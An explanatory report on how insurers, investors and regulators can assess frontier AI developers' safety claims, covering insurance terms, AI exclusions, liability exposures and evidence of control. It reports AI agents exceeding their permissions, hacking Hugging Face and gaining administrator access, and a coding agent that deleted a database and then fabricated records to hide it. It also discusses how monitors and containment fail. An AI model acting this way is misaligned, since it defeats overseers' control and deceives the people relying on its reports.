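# How insurers, investors and regulators can assess AI developers' safety assurance

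## Who judges AI developers' safety, and what each has at stake

Safety assurance is the evidence and argument a company offers to show that an AI system is acceptably safe. Engineers produce most of it, but many of the people who have to act on it are not engineers. They include underwriters deciding whether to sell a policy, fund managers deciding whether to buy shares, lenders considering a loan, and officials deciding whether to open an investigation. Few of them could examine an AI model themselves, so they rely on what the developer tells them and what outsiders have managed to check.

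The company under assessment may be a frontier developer or a deployer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a company as a frontier developer if it trains general-purpose models from scratch, or greatly extends them, and its systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art. A deployer is a business that uses such a model in its own product or operations, such as a bank that lets an AI agent (a system that plans and takes actions with little human oversight) work on customers' accounts. One company can be both, since developers run their own models in-house. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because the developer shapes what the model can do and tends to do, while the deployer chooses which files, accounts and tools it can access. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Air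 Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy and the courts made the airline, as deployer, honour it.

The question of whom to believe about AI developers' safety became urgent in 2026, when AI agents hacked into websites and insurers gained standard wording for excluding AI losses (Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). In November Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public for $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its prospectus, the disclosure document filed for investors, contained information relevant to insurers, investors and regulators. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) highlights the prospectus's warning that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. It also highlights the disclosure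 of unlimited indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) and of an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition regulator.

### One claim, five treatments

Suppose a developer says a new model "will not act outside its permissions." The permissions list what an agent may open, change, spend or send.

The developer's safety assurance for this claim is its own case: the tests it ran, a description of the sealed computing environment that confines the model, and an argument for why these suffice. Verification starts when someone checks the claim without relying on the developer's word. A tester might run the model on her own machines, put a forbidden folder within its reach, and read the system logs afterwards. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true.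 This narrow meaning is useful because it limits what can be concluded from the test. The tester has learned something about that folder and that version of the model, but not who at the company can switch the restrictions off.

An audit also examines people and procedures. An outside body asks who grants permissions, whether models in internal use have wider access than the public product, and what happened after earlier breaches, then states its conclusion. The reliability of that conclusion depends on the access and time the auditors had, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how reliable it is.

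Certification is a formal statement that an organisation or product meets a published standard. If the standard requires a written list of permissions for every agent and a yearly review, a company can earn the certificate honestly while its model still acts outside its authorised scope, because the certifier checked for the list and the review. A rating compares a developer with its competitors on a scale. An investor can learn from a "B" for controllability (the ability to keep a system within its authorised scope, notice when it leaves that scope, and stop or withdraw it) that the company did better than one with a "C", but both may be poor.

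No careful developer would claim to fully control its models. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes Anthropic telling investors that it had observed models "granting themselves permissions they had not been given" and that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". Assessors can usefully examine a weaker claim about how often a model behaves in unintended ways, under what conditions, how quickly the company notices, and how much damage the model can do before someone stops it.

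### How insurance works

In this example, which uses invented figures, a logistics firm deploys AI agents to book freight and move money. It pays a premium of $300,000 for a year's insurance. The policy has a limit of $10 million, the most the insurer will pay, and a self-insured retention of $1 million, the part of a loss the firm must bear before the insurer pays anything. An agent then cancels contracts it had no authority to touch. If the loss is $4 million, the firm bears $1 million and the insurer pays $3 million. If the loss is $15 million, the insurer pays its full $10 million and the firm bears the first $1 million and the last $4 million. A deductible works much like a retention but usually counts against the limit, so with a $1 million deductible the insurer would pay at most $9 million.

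An insurance policy may have exclusions, which are types of loss it expressly does not cover. If it excludes losses caused by autonomous AI, the insurer owes nothing for them.

The insurer based its premium on an estimated 2% chance each year of a loss that uses up the whole limit. To the resulting expected payout of $200,000, it added $100,000 for expenses, profit and the capital it must hold against a bad year. It may also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. If a reinsurer covers everything above $5 million on each claim, the insurer's worst-case loss on this policy halves. The calculation works best when customers' losses are independent. Trout and colleagues report that three providers' models account for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could bring claims from thousands of policyholders at once, which insurers call accumulation risk.

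The 2% is also an average. Suppose half the customers are careful firms with a 1% chance of the loss, half are careless firms with a 3% chance, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. The right price is $200,000 for a careful firm and $400,000 for a careless one, but all of them pay $300,000. Careful firms see that they are overpaying and leave, and the insurer then loses $100,000 a year on each customer who stays. This problem is called adverse selection. Moral hazard arises after the sale, when a firm that used to pay somebody to review its agents' permissions may stop because the insurer now carries most of the loss. The retention partly remedies this, since the firm still pays the first $1 million itself. Both problems arise because the insurer doesn't know how careful its customers are, which gives it a commercial reason to want evidence.

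### Four judges, one set of facts

A model's developer is the first to judge its safety, and has the best information but also a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that compete on capability, speed and market position while deciding when their own systems are too risky to release, and whose safety staff face pressure to sign off early. On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems "will remain under human control", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi had interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it automated its own research, and that it would not slow down alone. Outsiders cannot determine which account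 is more accurate by comparing these statements.

An insurer collects the same premium whether the developer doubles in value or stagnates, and it pays if things go badly. Trout and colleagues argue that this makes insurers a useful check on firms that sell assurance services, because those firms have no financial stake to match the risks they assess. The argument is persuasive, though the paper's corresponding author works for a company that underwrites AI risk. The same paper also suggests that underwriters may overestimate how well their policyholders manage AI risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed it adequately, while only one in five businesses in a separate survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys put different questions to different people, so the gap is only suggestive.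 Even so, a financial stake gives an insurer a reason to find out how well a developer manages risk, but not the knowledge itself. Insurers also have an interest in the industry's growth, because wider adoption of AI opens a new market for them, as Trout, Dattani and Kvist point out in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

Shareholders are in nearly the opposite position. Their potential gain is unlimited, but they can lose only what they invested, even if the company does far more damage than that to other people. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

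A lender to an AI developer wants its money back with interest and gets nothing extra if the developer grows quickly. It can worry about the developer's caution as much as about accidents, because caution can slow growth. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, which draws on the prospectus, slower growth could raise the risk of default under Anthropic's financing agreements because its income rises and falls with use while many of its computing costs are fixed.

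Regulators act on behalf of people who are neither investors nor policyholders. A prospectus is a poor guide to the risks these people face because it is written for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second document to cover them. Regulators also have weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit enough specialists or keep up with the pace of development.

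A simple calculation shows how much these positions differ. Suppose a developer is about to release a more autonomous model, and the only danger is a single incident large enough to bankrupt it. The incident has probability p. A judge gains G if it doesn't happen and loses L if it does. A judge who considers only the average outcome accepts the release when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, or equivalently when p is less than G / (G + L). The amounts below are invented.

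| Judge | Gain if nothing happens | Loss if the incident happens | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, counting benefit and harm to the public | $500 million | $50 billion | 1.0% |
| Insurer with a $500 million limit and a $12 million premium | $12 million | $488 million | 2.4% |
| Lender of $100 million | $3 million | $60 million | 4.8% |
| Shareholder with $100 million invested | $20 million | $100 million | 16.7% |

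If all four agree that the chance is 3%, the regulator and the insurer refuse while the lender and the shareholder accept, even though none of them has misread the evidence. Their ranking can change with the terms, since an insurer that could charge $25 million would accept any chance up to 5%. More generally, each judge's decision depends on the ratio of its gain to its loss, and each leaves out losses that fall on someone else.

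The thresholds also affect who will pay for better information. If the evidence puts the chance somewhere between 1% and 6%, the insurer needs a narrower range because its threshold lies within that one. The shareholder would say yes at either 1% or 6%, so it has little reason to commission an audit. Real shareholders, however, also have to consider lesser incidents, which can depress a share price too.

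Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reported that in late November Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. The delay fits Amodei's promise better than it fits Zvi's reading, though one delay is weak evidence. An insurer could see the delay as reducing risk, while a lender could see it as threatening the revenue needed to service the debt. For a regulator, the request for mandatory checks may matter more than the delay.

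Auditors and rating bodies differ somewhat from the four because they judge on other people's behalf and risk their fees and reputations. Brundage and colleagues observe that some readers want an audit to reduce uncertainty in a private decision, while others need it to support a commitment between parties who do not trust each other. One product cannot serve both groups well, because an audit deep enough for the second purpose involves more work than the first requires.

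### Why growth is easier to measure than control

Companies routinely record speed and scale. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, a thirteenfold rise from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to the updated filing cited in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Capability can also be measured. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can finish unaided doubles roughly every four months.

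It takes many clean tests to support the claim that a model will not act outside its permissions. If a tester sets a model 1,000 tasks, each with an opportunity to overstep, it may never do so. But a model that oversteps on 0.3% of tasks would still pass all 1,000 about one time in twenty, because 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. If that model handled a million such tasks a day, it would overstep about 3,000 times daily. Even this limited assurance assumes that the test tasks resemble real work and that the model behaves the same when it recognises a test.

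Failures in the field are also hard to count. Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven by dividing an index of incidents by an index of use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350% a year, so the ratio fell by more than 80% over the period. This is somewhat encouraging, and the ratio still fell when any single data series was removed. But the incident index combines press reports, lawsuits, and the developers' own counts of banned accounts and moderated content. None of these sources separates out cases in which a model exceeded its permissions, and they all omit breaches that nobody noticed. Trout and colleagues themselves think that capability is improving faster than reliability and that the worst incidents are getting worse.

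The gap may widen. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that AI-assisted research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Boston 25 News quoted the passage in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Assessors under time pressure also drift towards whatever is easiest to inspect. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against examining what is "most legible" instead of what carries the most risk, and underwriters and analysts can make the same mistake.

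### The order of an assessment

The steps below run in an order that lets each one narrow the next.

1. Fix the exposure. Write down who would lose what if the developer's claim proved false, and which contracts or policies would then pay. An agent that can only draft emails calls for much less evidence than one that can move funds.
2. Gather evidence of control: test results, logs, incident records, and proof that the company can stop or withdraw the model.
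3. Judge the audits and certificates. Find out who did the work, what access they had, which version of the model they saw, and what the standard demands.
4. Apply the law. It determines which checks the developer must undergo and who can sue whom, and a company's legal position may depend on the standards it followed, so this step draws on the one before.
5. Score the developer, keeping controllability apart from size and growth so that a strong figure for one cannot hide a weak figure for the other.
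6. Set the insurance terms. Price, limit, retention and exclusions should follow from the exposure and the score, and some losses will be too large for any private insurer.
7. Make the investment decision, with the insurance terms in hand. A refusal to insure, or a very low limit, may tell an investor how an outsider with money at risk sees the company, though it may also reflect a general shortage of cover.

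A regulator may stop after the fourth or fifth step, and a lender can go from the sixth directly to setting its own terms. Every assessor has to return to the first step after a new release, or after a new tool is added to an agent's permissions. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

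## The losses a developer faces and what current insurance covers

An exposure list is a table of the harms a developer could cause. Each row gives a harm, the people who could sue over it, the insurance policy that might pay, and the likely size of the claim. Underwriters can use the list to see which risks a policy would cover, and investors can see which losses the company would have to pay itself.

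Four types of policy matter most. Commercial general liability (CGL) insurance pays when a third party suffers bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Cyber insurance pays for security breaches, stolen data and system outages. Professional liability insurance, which technology companies usually buy as "technology errors and omissions" cover, pays when a faulty service costs a customer money. Directors and officers (D&O) insurance pays for claims against a company's leaders, including shareholder lawsuits.

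The table fills in the list for a frontier developer. Its policy and obstacle columns draw mainly on Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), a law firm's guide for policyholders, and on a review of AI exclusions in the National Law Review.

| Harm | Who could sue | Policy that might apply | Likely obstacle | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying protected works to train a model | Authors, music and news publishers | Professional liability | Intellectual-property exclusion | $1.5 billion in one settlement |
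| Death or injury linked to a chatbot | The user or surviving relatives | General liability | Generative-AI exclusion, or a dispute over whether the harm was accidental | Millions to tens of millions per case |
| False statements about a person or firm | The person or firm | General liability | Generative-AI exclusion | $110 million sought in one case |
| An agent acting outside its permissions | The customer, or the owner of a system the agent entered | Cyber or professional liability | Policy covers break-ins but not model failures | Depends on what the agent can reach |
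| Misleading investors about safety | Shareholders | D&O | AI exclusion | Depends on the fall in the share price |
| Promises to cover a customer's losses | The customer | Professional liability | Contractual-liability exclusion | Unlimited in some contracts |

Adding up the limits of all the policies in the third column would overstate the cover, because insurers can dispute which policy applies to a loss. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million when employees approved a transfer during a video call with deepfake copies of their colleagues. The National Law Review points out that a fraud of this kind can look like a crime, a cyber incident, a failure of internal controls or a management error, and each insurer can argue that the loss belongs under another policy.

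### Who can sue, and for how much

Trout and colleagues cite a count of some 800 AI-related lawsuits filed by US consumers in 2025, 140% more than in 2024. Many injury claims rest on negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Trout and colleagues expect US courts to keep deciding such cases by weighing the cost of a further precaution against its benefit, a test known as the Hand formula. As an invented example, suppose a monitoring system costing $2 million a year would have cut the yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 5% to 1%. It would have prevented an average of $4 million of harm a year, so a court could find the developer negligent for not using it. A developer's own test results can therefore hurt it in court if they show that it knew of a danger and had a cheap remedy.

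The largest loss on the list was a copyright settlement. In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors alleged that Anthropic had infringed the copyright in books it used to train its models. The company agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion plus interest, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026. Anthropic paid $300 million during 2025 and recorded the other $1.2 billion as a current liability on 30 June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*, which draws on the company's S-1 registration statement.

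Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover that sum. The Romanian business site CursDeGuvernare reports this, relying on an account of the S-1 in the trade publication Insurance Business. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), relaying the Financial Times, had already reported that Anthropic would pay some of the money from its own funds. None of these accounts gives the insurers' share, which could be anything from nothing to most of the settlement. An underwriter should read the passage in the S-1 on the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, then ask Anthropic for the insurers' share and for any letters in which an insurer refused to pay.

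Anthropic could afford the shortfall. According to Zvi's reading of the S-1, it held $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, so the entire settlement was about 1% of its liquid funds. But much of that money already has a use. Zvi also quotes the Wall Street Journal's figure of around $450 billion for Anthropic's cloud-computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel.

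The settlement leaves other copyright claims open. Some authors and publishers opted out and sued separately, and NDTV Profit lists further suits by music publishers including Universal, Sony and Warner Chappell, along with four actions in Canada. The music publishers have not specified how much they want in damages. US copyright law lets owners of registered works claim a set sum per work instead of proving what they lost. The size of such a claim therefore depends more on the number of works copied than on the harm to any one author.

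Deaths produce smaller claims, but there could be many of them. The family of a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT has sued OpenAI, and Trout and colleagues estimate that wrongful-death suits over chatbots could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, because the defendants are rich and the victims young. A Gartner analyst expects the number of deaths worldwide in which AI allegedly played some part to pass 2,000 by the end of 2026, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, which relays CNBC. Many of those deaths will never lead to a lawsuit, but a developer that settled 100 suits at $10 million each would pay $1 billion. Cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury, and a general liability insurer might argue that the injury was no accident because the company deployed the chatbot on purpose.

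In the defamation case, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google because an AI-generated summary in its search results falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the firm. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) reports that Wolf River claimed to have lost $24 million in sales in 2024 and sought $110 million in damages. The demand was more than four times the lost sales, so an underwriter who estimated severity from customers' direct losses would have set the figure far too low. Because a demand is not an award, the list should show both numbers.

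Section 230, a US federal provision passed in 1996, largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. It may protect AI companies less because they materially contribute to the content, according to a Moody's Analytics report that Hindustan Times cites.

The size of claims over agents is harder to estimate. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* recounts a string of cases, disclosed by leading developers since July 2026, in which agents acted outside their limits, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A customer whose own agent misbehaves can rely on its contract, though the contract may cap what it can recover. An outsider such as Hugging Face faces no such cap but must find a legal basis for its claim. The federal computer-fraud statute requires intentional access, which fits a human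 hacker better than a company whose agent exceeded its limits. Trout and colleagues describe a case in which a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database after an instruction to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. The cost of such an incident depends on what the agent could reach and whether a backup exists, so this row should be read alongside the developer's record of agents' permissions.

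The last two rows of the table matter more now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Buyers of newly issued shares can sue if a registration statement misled them on an important point, such as how well the company controls its models. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances use a safety problem reported inside a company to deny D&O cover, according to Hindustan Times. If insurers did this, managers would have a reason not to put such problems in writing. CursDeGuvernare reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities in some agreements with outside evaluators of its models and, for intellectual-property claims, in some customer contracts. An assessor should ask how many such customer contracts exist, because a single infringing output could trigger several of the indemnities.

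### One fault, many claims

The discussion so far takes each row of the list separately, which leaves out the accumulation risk from widely shared models. Trout and colleagues cite a figure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold over 80% of the market in which businesses pay to connect their software to a model.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms and collects $15 million a year in premiums (the figures are invented). Each firm has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $10 million, and the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is less than 1 in 500. Now suppose that 810 of the firms use models from three providers, with 270 firms relying on each, and that these firms' losses come only from defects in their provider's model. Each provider independently has a 1% chance a year of a defect, which costs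 every one of its customers $1 million. The insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year, but in about one year in 34 it pays at least $270 million, equal to 18 years of premiums.

The loss in this example is too high, because a defect need not harm every customer. Trout and colleagues point out that two systems built on the same model can fail at very different rates, depending on the safeguards around each. If a defect harmed only one customer in ten, the loss would be $27 million, which a well-funded insurer could survive. Underwriters therefore need to know how much customers' safeguards differ, as well as which provider they use. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims from one provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate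 policies*.

The same claims can also reach the developer, because an insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss (subrogation). A defective model could therefore bring many lawsuits, from customers' insurers as well as from customers.

Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers of deployers exclude losses that start with a failure of the underlying model. That would protect the insurers, but deployers would have no cover for a fault they cannot prevent, and they would have more reason to seek compensation from the developer. The exclusion would also be hard to apply, because without detailed logs it may be impossible to tell whether a false answer came from the model or from the deployer's setup.

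### Exclusions filed and exclusions in use

Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk still falls under policies that do not mention AI, Hindustan Times reports. This "silent" coverage can benefit policyholders, because older policies are often broadly worded and contain no AI exclusion. But it makes a dispute after a loss more likely, and the insurer has collected no premium for the risk.

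Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Two apply to general liability policies. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, while CG 40 48 removes it only for personal and advertising injury. Both bar a claim for libel by a chatbot, but only CG 40 47 bars a claim for a house that burns down because a chatbot gave wrong wiring instructions. The third, CG 35 08, applies to separate cover for products and completed operations, meaning harm from goods after their sale or from finished work.

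The ISO definition includes any trained system "with the ability to create content or responses". Trout and colleagues note that this groups agents that take actions with chatbots that only reply. Verisk is considering further exclusions, including one for agentic AI, which suggests that the current forms may not settle how insurers should treat agents.

The insurer WR Berkley went further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O and professional liability policies. Jones Day quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A frontier developer sells little besides such systems, so the exclusion would remove most of the cover it would want from a professional liability policy.

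Before an exclusion affects a policyholder's coverage, Verisk publishes a form, an insurer files it with a state regulator, the regulator approves it, and the insurer attaches it to the policy. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, but describes the rollout as limited. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the same number of records as "in force", and *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the exclusion is on thousands of policies.

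The number of filings doesn't show which description is right. An insurer that files one form in 40 states may account for 40 records without adding the form to any policy, while a single filing could apply to 10,000 policies. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, and a spokesman said that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Its filings are therefore weak evidence of how it treats customers. The only reliable evidence of a particular developer's coverage is the complete policy, including every endorsement (an added page that changes the terms).

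Coverage also depends on the policy's date. General liability insurance usually covers injuries that happen during the policy year, while professional, cyber and D&O policies usually cover claims made during it. If a developer's insurers add exclusions to all its policies in January 2027, its 2026 general liability policy may still cover a 2026 injury even if the injured person's family doesn't sue until 2028. But if a customer loses money in 2026 and first complains in 2028, the new exclusion in the professional liability policy would probably apply.

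Brokers and insurers disagree about whether exclusions are a good idea. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs the brokerage arm of Marsh, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that increased uncertainty and disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions, according to Hindustan Times. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, also warned of "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh represents buyers, so it has an interest in broad cover, but its argument has merit. If AI mainly causes familiar harms in a new way, sorting claims by whether AI was involved will split ordinary accidents between policies. Trout and colleagues see exclusions as a healthy correction, because insurers never priced the risk, but concede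 that exclusions alone leave customers without protection. Both arguments favour wording that separates new dangers from old ones, which a blanket exclusion does not do.

### Two wordings, one accident

Small differences in an exclusion's wording can determine whether a policy covers a claim. Bloomberg Law contrasts exclusions that apply to claims "for" a particular loss with broader ones that apply to claims "arising out of" AI-generated output.

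In a hypothetical case, a developer holds a conference, and its staff ask the company's own model to draw up the floor plan. The plan runs a power cable across a walkway. A manager approves the plan, and a visitor trips on the cable and breaks her hip. She sues for $2 million, claiming that the venue was unsafe. The developer has a general liability policy with a retention of $250,000.

If the policy excludes claims "for errors in AI-generated content", the insurer will probably have to pay $1.75 million, because the visitor's claim is for an unsafe walkway. She may not know that a model drew the plan. If the policy excludes claims "arising out of AI-generated content", the insurer can argue that the cable lay there because of the plan, and refuse to pay anything. The developer might still win the dispute, since US courts tend to read exclusions narrowly and in the policyholder's favour,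 as Jones Day points out. If its chance of winning were 40%, the cover for this accident would be worth $700,000 on average, before legal fees.

A developer can ask for a carve-back, an exception that restores cover for specified claims. Here it would restore cover for bodily injury where the use of AI was incidental. For a company whose staff use AI in nearly all their work, the carve-back could be worth more than a higher limit.

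### Policies that cover AI by name

Affirmative coverage is available only in small amounts. Munich Re, a reinsurer, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, and Trout and colleagues give the same ceiling for stand-alone AI policies generally. This ceiling is one-thirtieth of the Bartz settlement. Other AI cover comes as an endorsement to an existing policy, often with a sub-limit (a lower cap on one type of loss). Munich Re's HSB division launched a product for small and medium businesses in March 2026, and QBE sells an endorsement that covers fines under the EU's AI Act if the policyholder can show it complied with the Act's governance rules, according to AI Central.

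None of this cover comes close to meeting a frontier developer's needs. Semafor reported in 2025 that OpenAI had perhaps $300 million of cover for AI risks, though some sources disputed the figure. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of Testudo, a UK-based AI insurer affiliated with Lloyd's, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. He has an interest in advertising the shortage, but Anthropic itself has told investors that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms "or at all", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

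A policy that names AI can still leave a developer's loss uncovered. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover a model only if it is "declared and scheduled", meaning listed by name in the policy, and only for its declared purpose. Such a list goes out of date quickly. Zvi's account of Anthropic's 2026 mentions Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, so a policy that named only the earliest could have needed three amendments within the year. An underwriter can compare the policy's list with the developer's release log, and should include models in internal use in the comparison, since they may never appear on a public list.

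Other policies exclude "black-box" systems, those whose workings the policyholder cannot explain. No frontier developer can fully explain why its model produced a particular output, so an insurer could use this exclusion against almost any claim. The buyer should ask what would count as an explanation, because a developer can supply a log of an agent's actions but not a complete account of the model's internal reasoning.

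Even a harmless-looking definition of AI can leave a developer without cover. One policy form that Bloomberg Law quotes defines AI as a system using "human-defined objectives". Suppose an agent gives itself administrator rights without being asked and wipes a customer's files. The developer would say that the agent was pursuing the task a person had set. The insurer could reply that no human defined the objective of gaining those rights, so the AI policy doesn't cover the loss. If the developer's professional liability policy excludes anything arising out of AI, in Berkley's broad sense, that insurer will refuse too, and neither policy will pay.

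## Gathering evidence that a developer can control its systems

The exposure list shows what a loss of control could cost. To judge how likely that loss is, an assessor needs claims that evidence could disprove. "Our systems are controllable" is too vague to test, but it can be split into five narrower claims: the system stays within its authorised scope, the developer notices when it leaves that scope, the developer can stop or withdraw it, nobody can steal the model, and the developer pauses work when its own tests fail. A developer can do well on one and badly on another, so each needs its own evidence.

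Most of the written evidence comes in four kinds of document. A system card, published with a new model, describes what the model can do and how it performed in safety tests. A risk report covers the company's models and safeguards and assesses the dangers that remain. A safety case is a step-by-step argument that one system is safe enough for one use. An incident log is the company's dated record of the times a system acted outside its scope.

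| Claim | Document to request | Test that bears on it | Sign of weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stays within its authorised scope | System card, plus the safety case for internal use | Long, realistic tasks with forbidden files and accounts within reach | Tests cover only the public product or only short tasks |
| The developer notices departures | Incident log with the time of each departure, alert and response | Staged departures that the monitoring team doesn't expect | Outsiders found incidents before the developer did |
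| The developer can stop or withdraw the system | Records of emergency stops and drills | An unannounced order to stop a live run, repeated with part of the stopping system switched off | The company times the stop from the order, not from the departure |
| The model is secure against theft | Risk report, and a list of the people and programs able to copy the model | An attempt by hired testers to copy a dummy file stored in the same way | The company describes its policy but cannot count who has access |
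| The company pauses when its tests fail | Written thresholds, and minutes of past decisions to pause or continue | Comparison of the dates of failed tests with the dates of pauses and restarts | The conditions for restarting contain nothing measurable |

The fourth claim supports the third. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the copy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is tightening access to its weights. It also discloses that the company's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters in July. An underwriter should ask in writing whether the agents could have reached any weights through that access.

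Brundage and colleagues observe that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and that readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. An assessor can request the test plan, dated before the tests began, and check that every planned test has a result. The documents may also omit whole models. OpenAI's frontier governance framework covers models it has deployed externally and only "in some cases" those it uses internally. The model behind most of the July breach was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so an underwriter who had read all of OpenAI's system cards would probably have learned nothing about it. An assessor could find such gaps by comparing the documents with a list of every model in internal use.

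### Reading a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's guidelines cover this kind of training but not deployment.

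A simple safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot damage anyone else's systems because a sealed environment contains it, a monitor raises an alert if it gets out, and staff can then stop it. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads what a model does and writes. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these three layers fails once in 100 attempts and that the failures are independent. All three then fail together once in a million runs. But suppose staff also launch one run in 1,000 without the monitor or the stopping system. Containment still fails in one in 100 of those runs, which adds one uncontrolled escape per 100,000 runs, ten times the figure in the safety case. The July breach followed the same pattern. OpenAI had monitors on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the breach. It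 had also left off many of the safeguards that protect its public products. OpenAI was therefore relying almost entirely on containment, which failed even though OpenAI had tested and validated it.

Evidence that a monitor works is of little use without evidence that it was running. An assessor can ask for a record of which layers were active during each run above an agreed size, then check the logs for a few runs picked at random.

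The approval process also needs checking. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for research jobs in which a model acts as an agent, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions to move a model to the next stage. Assessors could ask how many of these decisions the group has reviewed and whether it has ever refused one.

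Good safety cases rest on claims that someone could prove false. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes four such claims that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, will examine at OpenAI. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion (a model covertly working against its developer's intentions), that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A single attempt found in the logs would disprove the third claim.

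### What each kind of test can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with agreed scoring that can be used to compare models. However, a high score mostly reflects ability, and a capable model may be harder to contain. A benchmark would not show how often the freight-booking agent in the earlier example cancels contracts without authority.

A performance evaluation could estimate how often the agent fails. The tester gives the same agent, with the same tools and permissions, a large sample of realistic freight jobs and counts the failures. Trout and colleagues compare this to penetration testing, in which insurers or their clients pay someone to attack a computer network, and think the scores could also help insurers set premiums. The result applies only to that agent in that set-up, on jobs like those in the sample.

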